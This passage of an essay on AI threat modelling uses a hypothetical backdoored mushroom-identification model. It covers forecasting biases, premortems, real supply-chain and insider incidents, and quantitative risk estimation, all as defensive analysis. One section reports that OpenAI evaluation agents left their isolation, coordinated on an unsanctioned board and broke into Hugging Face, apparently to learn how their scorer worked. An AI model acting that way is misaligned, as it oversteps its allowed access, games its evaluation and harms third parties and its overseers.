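In the 2002 experiment, each role-play forecast also involved more people, about six compared with fewer than two for each unaided forecast. Pooling opinions improves most forecasts, but Armstrong estimates that it usually reduces error by about 12 per cent, whereas role-playing roughly halved it. Interaction between the players is therefore a more likely explanation than the number of people, though an experiment with equal numbers would test this better.

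### Would it work for a saboteur?

Green's participants chose from a list of three to six possible decisions that included the real one. A team worried about sabotage has no such list. Choosing "poison the training data" from four options would be fairly easy, but the team has to think of that option first. Green also said he was not testing the methods as sources of strategic ideas. Thinking about an attacker may still give a team useful ideas, even if it doesn't let them predict what the attacker will do.

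Covert sabotage also differs from these disputes in that MushroomAI's manager doesn't know there is an opponent. The nurses knew they were in a dispute with management, and each side responded to the other's moves. The closest case is the one Green later dropped, a decision about drug policy that involved no interaction between opposing parties. It was the only case in which game theorists beat the role-players, but the role-players were still right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for unaided judgement. Acting out a decision may therefore help even without an opponent, though one case can't establish that.

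Parts of the mushroom roadmap do involve two people dealing with each other. In March, BadMushroom offers to look for improvements, and in June the manager decides whether to accept the model. A security team could act out both meetings, giving one participant the contractor's secret aim and another the manager's budget and deadline. In the published story, the manager never asks for a copy of the data because Dridi and colleagues wrote it that way. Someone playing the manager might ask, and the player with the secret aim would have to invent an excuse on the spot, which would teach the team something it could not learn from a written persona.

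In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, so a working project manager would suit the manager's part better than a security specialist. Repeating the exercise with different players would also help, because the less common outcomes can be informative. In an earlier study of a negotiation over journal royalties, the estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12 per cent with unaided judgement and 42 per cent with role-playing. Both methods therefore wrongly predicted an agreement, but Armstrong points out that the 42 per cent estimate would have justified taking precautions.

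If the contractor in a similar experiment on MushroomAI got the model accepted in eight runs out of ten, the team would learn that its acceptance procedure was weak, but it would learn nothing about how many contractors are hostile.

### Why more detail can seem more likely

A story with an added detail cannot be more probable than the same story without it. If $B$ is an outcome and $A$ is any further detail, then

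$$P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(B \text{ without } A).$$

The last term can't be negative, so $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$, which is the conjunction rule. Suppose $B$ is the death of a user the app misled and $A$ is the presence of a backdoor. Deaths with a backdoor are only some of these deaths, and deaths caused by a backdoor that a rival company paid for are fewer still.

People often judge a more detailed version of a scenario to be more probable, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The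 geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with the invasion.

The forecasters also gave a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 per cent by itself, but 0.36 per cent together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students made the same error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America. They gave it 2.2 per cent on average, but 3.1 per cent when the question specified an earthquake in California as the cause.

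#### Adding a motive

One experiment, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1983, bears directly on attacker personas. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered but secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked how likely a police investigation was to make several possible findings. One finding was that he had killed an employee, but half the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. That version excludes every other motive, such as revenge or self-defence, yet students ranked it as more likely. Half of those who saw the motive rated the killing as more likely than drug addiction, another of the possible findings, compared with 23 per cent of those who did not.

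Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, is fairly likely on its own and doesn't come to mind immediately. The motive in a well-written persona has the same qualities. JoLynn Dobney's 25-cent library fine has all three, so she is a memorable attacker, but a team might also overrate her.

Dates may add to the problem. In *Temporal explanations*, Kelly and Khemlani (2023) found that participants given conflicting timelines preferred an explanation involving further events to simply rejecting one of the claims. The researchers describe this as a new type of conjunction fallacy.

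#### Disputes about the fallacy

The forecasters in Istanbul can be defended, because each saw only one version of the question and so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others might not have considered. If so, the others' estimates were too low because they had overlooked that route. An attack story can likewise introduce a manager to backdoors, and the manager's estimate ought to rise. It should then rise at least as much for sabotage in general as for BadMushroom's version of it.

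That defence doesn't apply to people who saw both versions. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second.

Some psychologists object that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", so participants may be giving sensible answers to a different question. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated this with a bet that didn't use the word. Participants could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't occur unless the shorter one does, but 65 per cent of those playing for real money chose the longer one.

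However, wording makes a large difference. When the health survey question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped from 65 to 25 per cent. When participants also estimated how many of the men were over 55, it dropped to 11 per cent. Before discussing what a hostile lead developer would do, a threat-modelling team can similarly ask how many of 100 outsourced projects would have one.

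#### Several stories at once

Writing several scenarios does not necessarily solve the problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and tried scenario exercises on some of them, as he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As the experts worked through alternative futures in detail, they found more and more of them plausible, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes and who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea.

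A team that wrote separate stories about a rival company, a murderer and a blackmailer could make the same mistake. The team might give each story a small probability, and the total might be far more than it would have given to sabotage of any kind. Adding up the probabilities would at least expose the inconsistency.

### The branches nobody drew

A roadmap also omits things, and readers may not notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is like an attack tree, but its branches are causes of failure instead of ways to attack. Theirs had four to eight main branches, including an insufficient battery charge, a defective fuel system and "all other problems".

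In one test, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and divided them among the branches of a tree of possible causes. Some saw the full tree, with seven branches, and others saw a version with three of them removed. If the full-tree group put 40 cases under those three branches, to take a made-up figure, the other group should have added about 40 cases to "all other problems". That group added far too few and spread the rest over the branches they could see. College students made the same mistake.

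Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches had only small effects. But when they split one branch into two, people gave the two parts together more weight than the original branch. Splitting "hostile contractor" into a rival's agent and a blackmailer might therefore make contractors look more dangerous, even without any new information about them.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the missing cases. People may fail to think of causes the tree leaves out. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow identified failure to think of missing causes as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and uncertainty about categories as adding to it.

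Omissions are harder to notice in the mushroom roadmap than in the pruned tree, because the roadmap follows a single path and has no "all other problems" branch. A manager who reads it must remember, unprompted, that the model file could contain malware, or that even a model nobody has tampered with mistakes death caps for edible species. The mechanics repaired cars for a living and still did not notice missing branches, so a manager commissioning a first AI model is unlikely to do better.

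A box marked "other attacks" at the end of the roadmap would probably not help much, since the pruned trees had one. Naming the branches that the story doesn't follow, even in one line each, should be more effective. The list could come from another method, such as STRIDE.

### Explaining a failure that has not happened

These results come from people judging a story or diagram supplied by someone else. Asking people to produce the explanations themselves may work better. A popular way to do this is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. The project leader tells the team that its plan has failed spectacularly. Each member independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, then the members take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

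Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred, which he called prospective hindsight, makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the paper does not support the word "correctly". Participants who imagined that an event had definitely occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons than those who considered that it might, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

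Looking back from the future also made little difference by itself when Mitchell and colleagues varied an event's timing and its certainty separately. Certainty had a strong influence. When the event was certain, explanations were longer and contained a larger share of specific incidents. A team exploring the mushroom case could therefore skip pretending that it is already 2025. It could tell everyone that a user has died, or will certainly die, after trusting the app, and ask them to explain how.

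#### Later tests of the premortem

Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin, but describes two later experiments. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, the premortem group regained the most confidence. The experiment shows that a premortem changes people's confidence in a plan, but not that their new level of confidence is closer to what the plan deserves.

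Gallop and colleagues came closer to testing quality in 2016. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team got the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams produced more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and better changes to the plan. They also found more of the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

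That last measure is valuable because it compares the teams' ideas with actual events, whereas most studies of threat modelling compare ideas with a list written by experts. But in a premortem that follows Klein's steps, team members also write alone before they speak, and everybody has to contribute. Either practice could improve a brainstorming session too, so the result is better evidence for the whole procedure than for imagining that failure is certain.

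The method may also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a conference poster, reports that it reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. For a company like MushroomAI, a villain in the contractor's office is a convenient outside cause. A manager asked to explain the user's death might describe BadMushroom at length and never mention the single pass mark in the contract. The session leader could counter this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the company itself could have removed.

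### Finding possibilities and judging their likelihood

Scenarios are much easier to justify as a way to find possibilities than as a way to estimate probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman similarly accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but thought them highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probability. This is partly because people overestimate the probability of a plan made of likely steps, such as BadMushroom's scheme, and underestimate the probability of a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. An app, for example, can go wrong by accident in many ways that nobody would bother to write up as a story.

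Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but can make it more useful. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an inflation forecast of 6 to 9 per cent, which is more likely to be wrong than one of 3 to 12 per cent but may be more valuable to someone making a decision. Similarly, "A supplier might tamper with the model" is almost impossible to act on. "The lead developer alters the labels in April" is less probable, but it gives the manager a reason to keep a copy of the March dataset. That copy would also expose a different developer who altered different labels in May, so keeping it can be worthwhile even if the story never comes true exactly as the team wrote it.

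Finding possibilities and estimating their likelihood call for different instructions. A team looking for possibilities should treat the failure as certain and hold back objections about likelihood, as both the premortem and the hybrid method's brainstorming session require. Those instructions would distort an estimate, because people following them set likelihood aside. It would make sense to ask for the estimate separately, preferably from people who did not help write the story, and to start with the broad outcome before anyone reads the story.

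## Recorded attacks and practitioner surveys

A team can compare the attackers it has invented with court rulings, incident reports and surveys, which show what attackers have done to AI systems. The two cases closest to BadMushroom come from Chinese companies. In each, an insider interfered with model training or its data, apparently to gain computing resources.

### Two insiders and their employers' computers

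In August 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu. An internal memo alleged that he was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, and that in June and July he altered code to disrupt the training of a research project's models (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). In October, social media posts claimed that the attack had involved 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

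ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) calls a lawsuit against an intern for such a large sum unusual. The court found that Tian had broken his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report from October 2026. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong, but 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) quotes him calling it a "vigilante act".

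The award was one-sixteenth of the claim. The damage may have been smaller than ByteDance alleged, or the company may have been unable to prove its losses. ByteDance says the motive was resentment, while Tian says it was a mixture of retaliation and helping colleagues. An analyst basing a persona on this case would have to record both versions. Neither is much like the "financial, political, or purely evil" motives that Dridi and colleagues suggest for BadMushroom.

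Tian would probably have passed a reference check. He had interned at ByteDance for three years, and a paper he wrote with its commercial technology team later won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (聯合新聞網, *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*).

*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes the second case, which led to a criminal conviction. An engineer at a Beijing company worked in a department that made short dramas with AI. In the summer of 2024, the department told its staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers and warned that they would lose access to the old one. On 3 September, four weeks after the last notice, the engineer logged in to the old servers with his existing account. He found none of his own department's files there and deleted those of the AI games department.

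Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later and stopped the deletion. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including years of training material and models it had developed itself. A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison.

He claimed he thought nobody needed the files any more. But investigators found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's computers, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for it. Without evidence of that agreement, the deletion might have passed for carelessness. Incident records can include sabotage only if somebody recognises it.

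Both insiders disrupted training, and neither is known to have tried to change what a finished model would tell its users. BadMushroom, in contrast, needs training to go well. The Beijing case supports one of the webinos personas, the former employee whose access nobody had revoked. The engineer still worked for the company, but he had kept access he was supposed to lose. Closing his old account on time would have prevented the deletion, whatever his motive.

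### The infected YOLO package

Ultralytics distributes its YOLO detectors as a package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site from which developers download software. In December 2024, an unidentified attacker added a cryptocurrency miner to the package. Such code uses other people's computers to earn money for the attacker, so the motive was almost certainly financial. OSV's official record of the incident, *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), states that the added code downloaded and ran the miner when a user created a YOLO model.

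The attack can be set out like BadMushroom's roadmap, using dates from *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) and the security company ReversingLabs.

| Date | What happened | What defenders could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | The project fixes a weakness in its automated release process, but reintroduces it ten days after announcing the problem | The return of the weakness, by testing for it again |
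| By 5 Dec 2024 | The attacker exploits the weakness to publish an infected version | Code in the package that is not in the public source code |
| 5 Dec 2024 | The maintainers publish a replacement that contains the same malicious code, then a clean version | The same mismatch |
| 7 Dec 2024 | The attacker publishes two more infected versions with a stolen access token | Releases with no matching activity in the source code |

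A miner is fairly easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy. The company's announcement of version 8.3.44 would not have alerted users who missed the miner, because it did not mention the attack or the infected versions, according to Waldman in *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. Scenario writers would find it hard to invent the maintainers' failed first repair, because they tend to assume that an attack ends once the defenders know about it. In this case, the attacker had already stolen a token that remained valid after the clean release.

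PyPI's records of how each version was published helped investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first infected versions came through Ultralytics' own release process. The later two had no record of coming through that process, which suggested that they had been uploaded with the token. Checking these records would have given a customer reason to reject the last two versions, but not the first ones.

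ReversingLabs reports about 60 million downloads of the package. That figure covers the package as a whole, so it indicates how many people the attacker might have reached, not how many were infected.

A threat model for MushroomAI that focused on the contractor's loyalty could miss this attack. An honest lead developer might install an infected package while building a detector, and the miner would then run on the training computers. The model's accuracy score would not reveal the miner, which can run without changing the detector's answers.

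### Stolen credentials and the spread of an attack

The 2026 attack on LiteLLM, software that lets programs use language models from many companies, targeted credentials. *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on Python's public forum, quoted a warning that version 1.82.8 sent every credential it could find to a remote server. The person who posted the warning was unsure whether to believe it because the version no longer appeared on the package's page.

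PyPI (2026) later reported that people and automated systems had downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times. Attackers can use the passwords and access tokens they steal this way to infect other packages and collect more credentials, a cycle that PyPI says continues for as long as it works.

Persona exercises usually start by asking who would want to attack the company, but most companies that downloaded LiteLLM had no particular attacker to name. Some may not have known they used it, because other packages can install it automatically. A persona for this attacker would describe someone who wants credentials, has no grudge against the victim, and targets anyone who installs the package.

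Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on PyTorch, one of the main tools for building neural networks. The attacker published a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's components, and some users' computers installed it instead of the real one. The malicious package collected usernames and files from their home directories.

PyPI received 13 user reports through its malware-reporting feature, or about one for every 9,000 downloads. This suggests that a few attentive users protected many others, though the ratio is not a detection rate because many downloads are automatic and some people reported the malware elsewhere. A backdoored model made for one customer, like the mushroom app, would not have so many users to examine it.

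### When the attacker is an AI agent

AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. The agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

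An August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

*Access* is the part of a persona that carries over most easily to AI agents. A team can list the networks, accounts and tools an agent can reach, as it would for a contractor. But the agents were isolated only in the design, so a team should test an agent's actual access as well as read the design.

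*Skills* also carry over to AI agents, and in one respect they are easier to assess than a person's, because developers can test a model before giving it access. Testing a single agent may not be enough, though, because 700 agents sharing what they find could succeed where each would fail alone. A persona describes only one person, so Duddu and colleagues' idea of listing what one attacker lacks and another could supply would be useful.

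Motive is the hardest part of a persona to transfer to AI agents. The motives suggested for a persona non grata, which are money, revenge, recognition and amusement, don't fit METR's account. A security team at Hugging Face listing its enemies would have had no reason to include agents taking a test for another company. It would have had a better chance of anticipating them by asking what the site held that could help an agent with a task set elsewhere.

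The distinction between goal and motive is still useful. The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. If so, the operator could have removed the reason for the attack by changing the evaluation, while Hugging Face could only make the break-in harder. "Motive" here means the result that best explains the agents' actions, and does not imply that they had feelings or wanted anything in the human sense. METR offered its own explanation only tentatively.

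Other details in a human persona could mislead when the attacker is an AI agent. An agent does not sleep through the early morning, as the student in Microsoft's set does. Two of Moeckel's interviewees thought the threat of prosecution restrained criminals more than states, but it has no obvious direct effect on an agent. The threat may affect the company operating the agent, so a scenario of this kind needs a second persona for an operator who means no harm and has misjudged how well the agents are contained.

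Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' asset-based method leaves out motive, so it would not have depended on any of this. That omission is an advantage when nobody knows in advance what an agent might try to obtain, although it looked like a gap when the attacker was a contractor.

### Simpler routes and ordinary motives

Research on machine-learning security has often concentrated on attackers who use mathematics to fool a model, for example by computing gradients, which show how the model's output would change if the input changed slightly. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that actual attackers generally use simpler tactics. In one of their case studies, phishing pages that had given a commercial image-based detector trouble used tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos, which need no knowledge of the model.

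The recorded cases fit this argument. The engineer in Beijing used an old account, and the YOLO attacker used a known weakness and a leftover token. Smith and Ingram also argue that ordinary cyber-attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access to the system.

BadMushroom already has that access, so data poisoning is one of the simple methods for him. The finding that real attackers avoid complicated methods is therefore much weaker evidence that a hostile contractor won't try to plant a backdoor than that an outsider won't.

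The recorded motives are a more serious problem for the mushroom story. The attackers in these cases wanted computing power, storage, digital money or credentials, and none of them needed the model to give a wrong answer. Smith and Ingram, however, write that attackers are shifting from conventional objectives towards manipulating the outputs of AI systems. A backdoor is worth the effort only to someone who wants a particular wrong answer later. Scenario writers who choose a backdoor attack should be able to explain what the attacker would gain from that answer, which the mushroom story never does.

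#### What practitioners report

Surveys can include companies that suffered attacks never reported in court or in a newspaper. In 2020, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. This is evidence of poor preparation in a small group, but it doesn't show how often these organisations were attacked.

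For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and compared how the practitioners' companies used AI with the assumptions behind the six attacks that researchers study most. All six attacks were relevant to systems in use, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have in practice.

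An outsourced trainer has that information, so the criticism applies less to BadMushroom than to most attackers in the literature. A security team using the survey would first need to find out how its company obtains its models. If staff train them on data that no outsider can alter, a hostile contractor is a low-priority threat, but the company might still be attacked through software it downloads, such as YOLO or LiteLLM.

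The respondents in both samples agreed to answer questions about security, so they may be more aware of the subject than people who did not. Employers may also discourage staff from discussing attacks. Respondents can report only the attacks they know about, however large the sample. A manager in MushroomAI's position would honestly answer that nobody had ever tampered with the company's model. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face incident, so neither can show how practitioners assess attacks by agents on that scale.

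### Incidents and exercises

Catalogues of attacks on AI can include many carried out by researchers, even when they look like records of crime. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) reports analysing 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, but the sources it lists add up to 88: 15 from MITRE's ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature.

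MITRE labels each case study in ATLAS as either an incident or an exercise, so "real-world" is a generous description of the collection. In one incident, from 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to repeat offensive remarks. In one exercise, Microsoft's own security team attacked one of the company's internal services. Both kinds of case study are useful to a defender, but only the incidents show that people outside a security team had a reason to attack.

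A scenario writer can take a feasible sequence of steps from either an incident or an exercise. The motive should come from an incident, because people in an exercise usually attack to test a system or publish a result. Counting incidents and exercises together can also mislead readers about which targets attackers prefer. Tidjon and Khomh found that convolutional neural networks, long used for image recognition, were among the most frequent targets in their collection. This could reflect criminals' interests, but it could equally reflect how many researchers were working on images at the time.

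They also examined 854 collections of machine-learning code and found that the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service, which makes a system unavailable, and buffer overflow, a long-familiar programming error in which a program writes more data than the allotted memory can hold. One of the components behind the most severe vulnerabilities was pickle, the file format that Trail of Bits warned about in its review of YOLOv7. These counts don't show that anyone exploited the vulnerabilities, but they suggest that a team could find many ordinary flaws to fix before turning to trained-in backdoors.

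### Long delays and missing cases

In the recorded attacks on AI software, most of the delay came before the attack. The weakness at Ultralytics was open for more than three months, and the engineer's old account was open for four weeks. Somebody noticed the damage fairly soon after it began. In BadMushroom's roadmap, by contrast, the longest delay comes after the attack, with eight months between the delivery of the model and its effect.

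The best-known example of a patient attacker comes from outside AI. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz-utils, a widely used package of compression tools, for more than two years and gained its maintainer's trust. Early in 2024, the software began to include hidden code that could have given the attacker access to other people's computers. An engineer discovered the code by chance in March 2024, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer. PyPI's advice to developers cites this case because the code was inside an archive that neither people nor security tools could easily review.

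The Jia Tan case makes BadMushroom's offer to improve the model somewhat more plausible, since Jia Tan also gained trust by being helpful before planting a backdoor in xz Utils. Luck played a large part in the discovery of that backdoor, which a developer found while investigating slow SSH logins. A backdoor trained into a detector would not cause the same delay, because a clean and a backdoored network of the same design do the same amount of calculation for each photograph.

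There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a backdoor trained into a deployed model harmed anyone. The published demonstrations, such as Gu and colleagues' street signs, are experiments. The lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that no such attack has happened, because confirming one requires someone to notice a wrong answer, suspect sabotage instead of ordinary error, find the trigger or the altered data, and publish the result.

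The effect can be put into numbers. If there have been $n$ such attacks and each has an independent probability $d$ of becoming publicly known, the chance that none is on record is

$$(1-d)^n.$$

Suppose 20 such attacks have happened. If each had a 50 per cent chance of becoming known, the chance that none would be on record is about one in a million. That chance rises to 67 per cent if each attack had only a 2 per cent chance of becoming known.

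The empty record still sets a loose limit on how many attacks have occurred. With the same 2 per cent chance of discovery for each attack, 150 attacks would all go undiscovered only about 5 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody can measure the real one without knowing about the attacks that stayed hidden. Security teams could estimate part of it by planting harmless backdoors in test models and counting how many their reviewers find.

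## Estimating how likely a scenario is

A team can't look up how likely the mushroom scenario is, because nobody can count the backdoor attacks that stayed hidden. It has to break the scenario into steps, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Engineers have long done this for nuclear plants and aircraft. In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI and their collaborators published two papers that adapt the approach to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

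Both papers are about people who use AI to attack other people's computers, such as a gang that writes ransomware with a chatbot's help. BadMushroom attacks an AI system, so the papers' method applies to him, but their figures do not.

### From a story to a formula

A team first has to choose which scenarios to estimate. Murray and colleagues describe each candidate by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). The actors fall into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable state teams. Combining the three lists gives 560 possibilities. They then remove unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour attacks that have been common. The cyber study ended up with nine scenarios.

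Preferring common attacks makes the estimates easier because there are more data, but a similar filter would probably exclude BadMushroom, since there is no confirmed case like his. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection leans towards familiar attacks, and defend it by saying that they look only a year ahead.

For each scenario that survives, the expected harm per year is

$$R = N \times f \times P \times H,$$

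where $N$ is the number of actors, $f$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the harm from each success. Suppose 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage. (These figures are invented.) Keeping $N$ and $f$ apart is useful because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster, and those changes call for separate estimates.

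The probability of success usually needs the most work. The analysts divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, and estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous ones have worked. The product of these conditional probabilities is $P$. Where either of two techniques would be enough, as at an OR node in an attack tree, they use the probability that at least one works. If trying one technique rules out the other, they also have to estimate which one the attacker will choose.

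Smaller steps are easier to match with evidence, but Murray and colleagues warn against dividing an attack too finely. Experts may each imagine a different version of a narrow step, and the combined estimate may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind. If steps overlap, the same obstacle is also counted twice. In the mushroom case, "the manager overlooks the poor class scores" and "the model passes acceptance" are largely the same event, so multiplying their probabilities would make the attack look too unlikely.

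### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The cyber study began with estimates for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues took these from incident reports, police and government figures, and security companies, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer and wrote a false justification for each. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer and one set of numbers.

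The researchers then had to estimate how much AI would change each factor. They tied these estimates to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. An expert would consider an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones, then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using it would get into a company's network.

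For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had 50 values to estimate per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

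This took weeks or months, so a language model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The researchers gave it five expert personas, including an experienced "red team operator", and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario and compared them with the humans. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, possibly because the personas were too similar, and they sometimes assigned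 less risk to a more capable AI system. One human expert also erred, giving a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, calculates the annual harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts were. Each run uses only one expert's ranges because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others.

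For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. These increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top state teams and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers in these cases, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the baseline, which lowered the averages, so part of the apparent fall is a side effect of the estimation. No single factor explained most of the change across all nine scenarios.

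Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### The mushroom scenario with invented numbers

The same arithmetic works for BadMushroom if the starting point is an outsourced project instead of a gang's attempt. The steps in the table follow the roadmap by Dridi and colleagues, but every probability is invented. Each is the probability of that step given that the steps above it have happened.

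| Step | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile developer holds the job | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The backdoored model passes acceptance | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| The company releases the app | 0.7 | 0.0063 |
| Someone places a trigger on a death cap | 0.1 | 0.00063 |
| A user scans the mushroom and eats it | 0.05 | 0.0000315 |

The result is about 3 poisonings per 100,000 projects. The last probability has to cover several things, including whether the app reacts to a physical trigger, which Dridi and colleagues did not test.

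A control that halves any one factor halves the result, to about 1.6 in 100,000, but some factors are much harder to halve than others. To bring acceptance down from 0.9 to 0.45, the manager would need a test that stops more than half of all backdoored models. Lowering acceptance by only 0.05 would reduce the risk by less than 6 per cent, whereas lowering the trigger step by 0.05 would halve it.

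Mistakes in the estimates carry through to the result in the same way. If hostile developers are ten times as common as assumed, the result rises to about 3 in 10,000, and if they are ten times rarer, it falls to 3 in a million. Only the three small factors can be ten times too low, since 0.9 and 0.7 are already close to 1. If all three were ten times too low, about 3 projects in 100 would end in a poisoning, and if all three were ten times too high, 3 in 100 million would.

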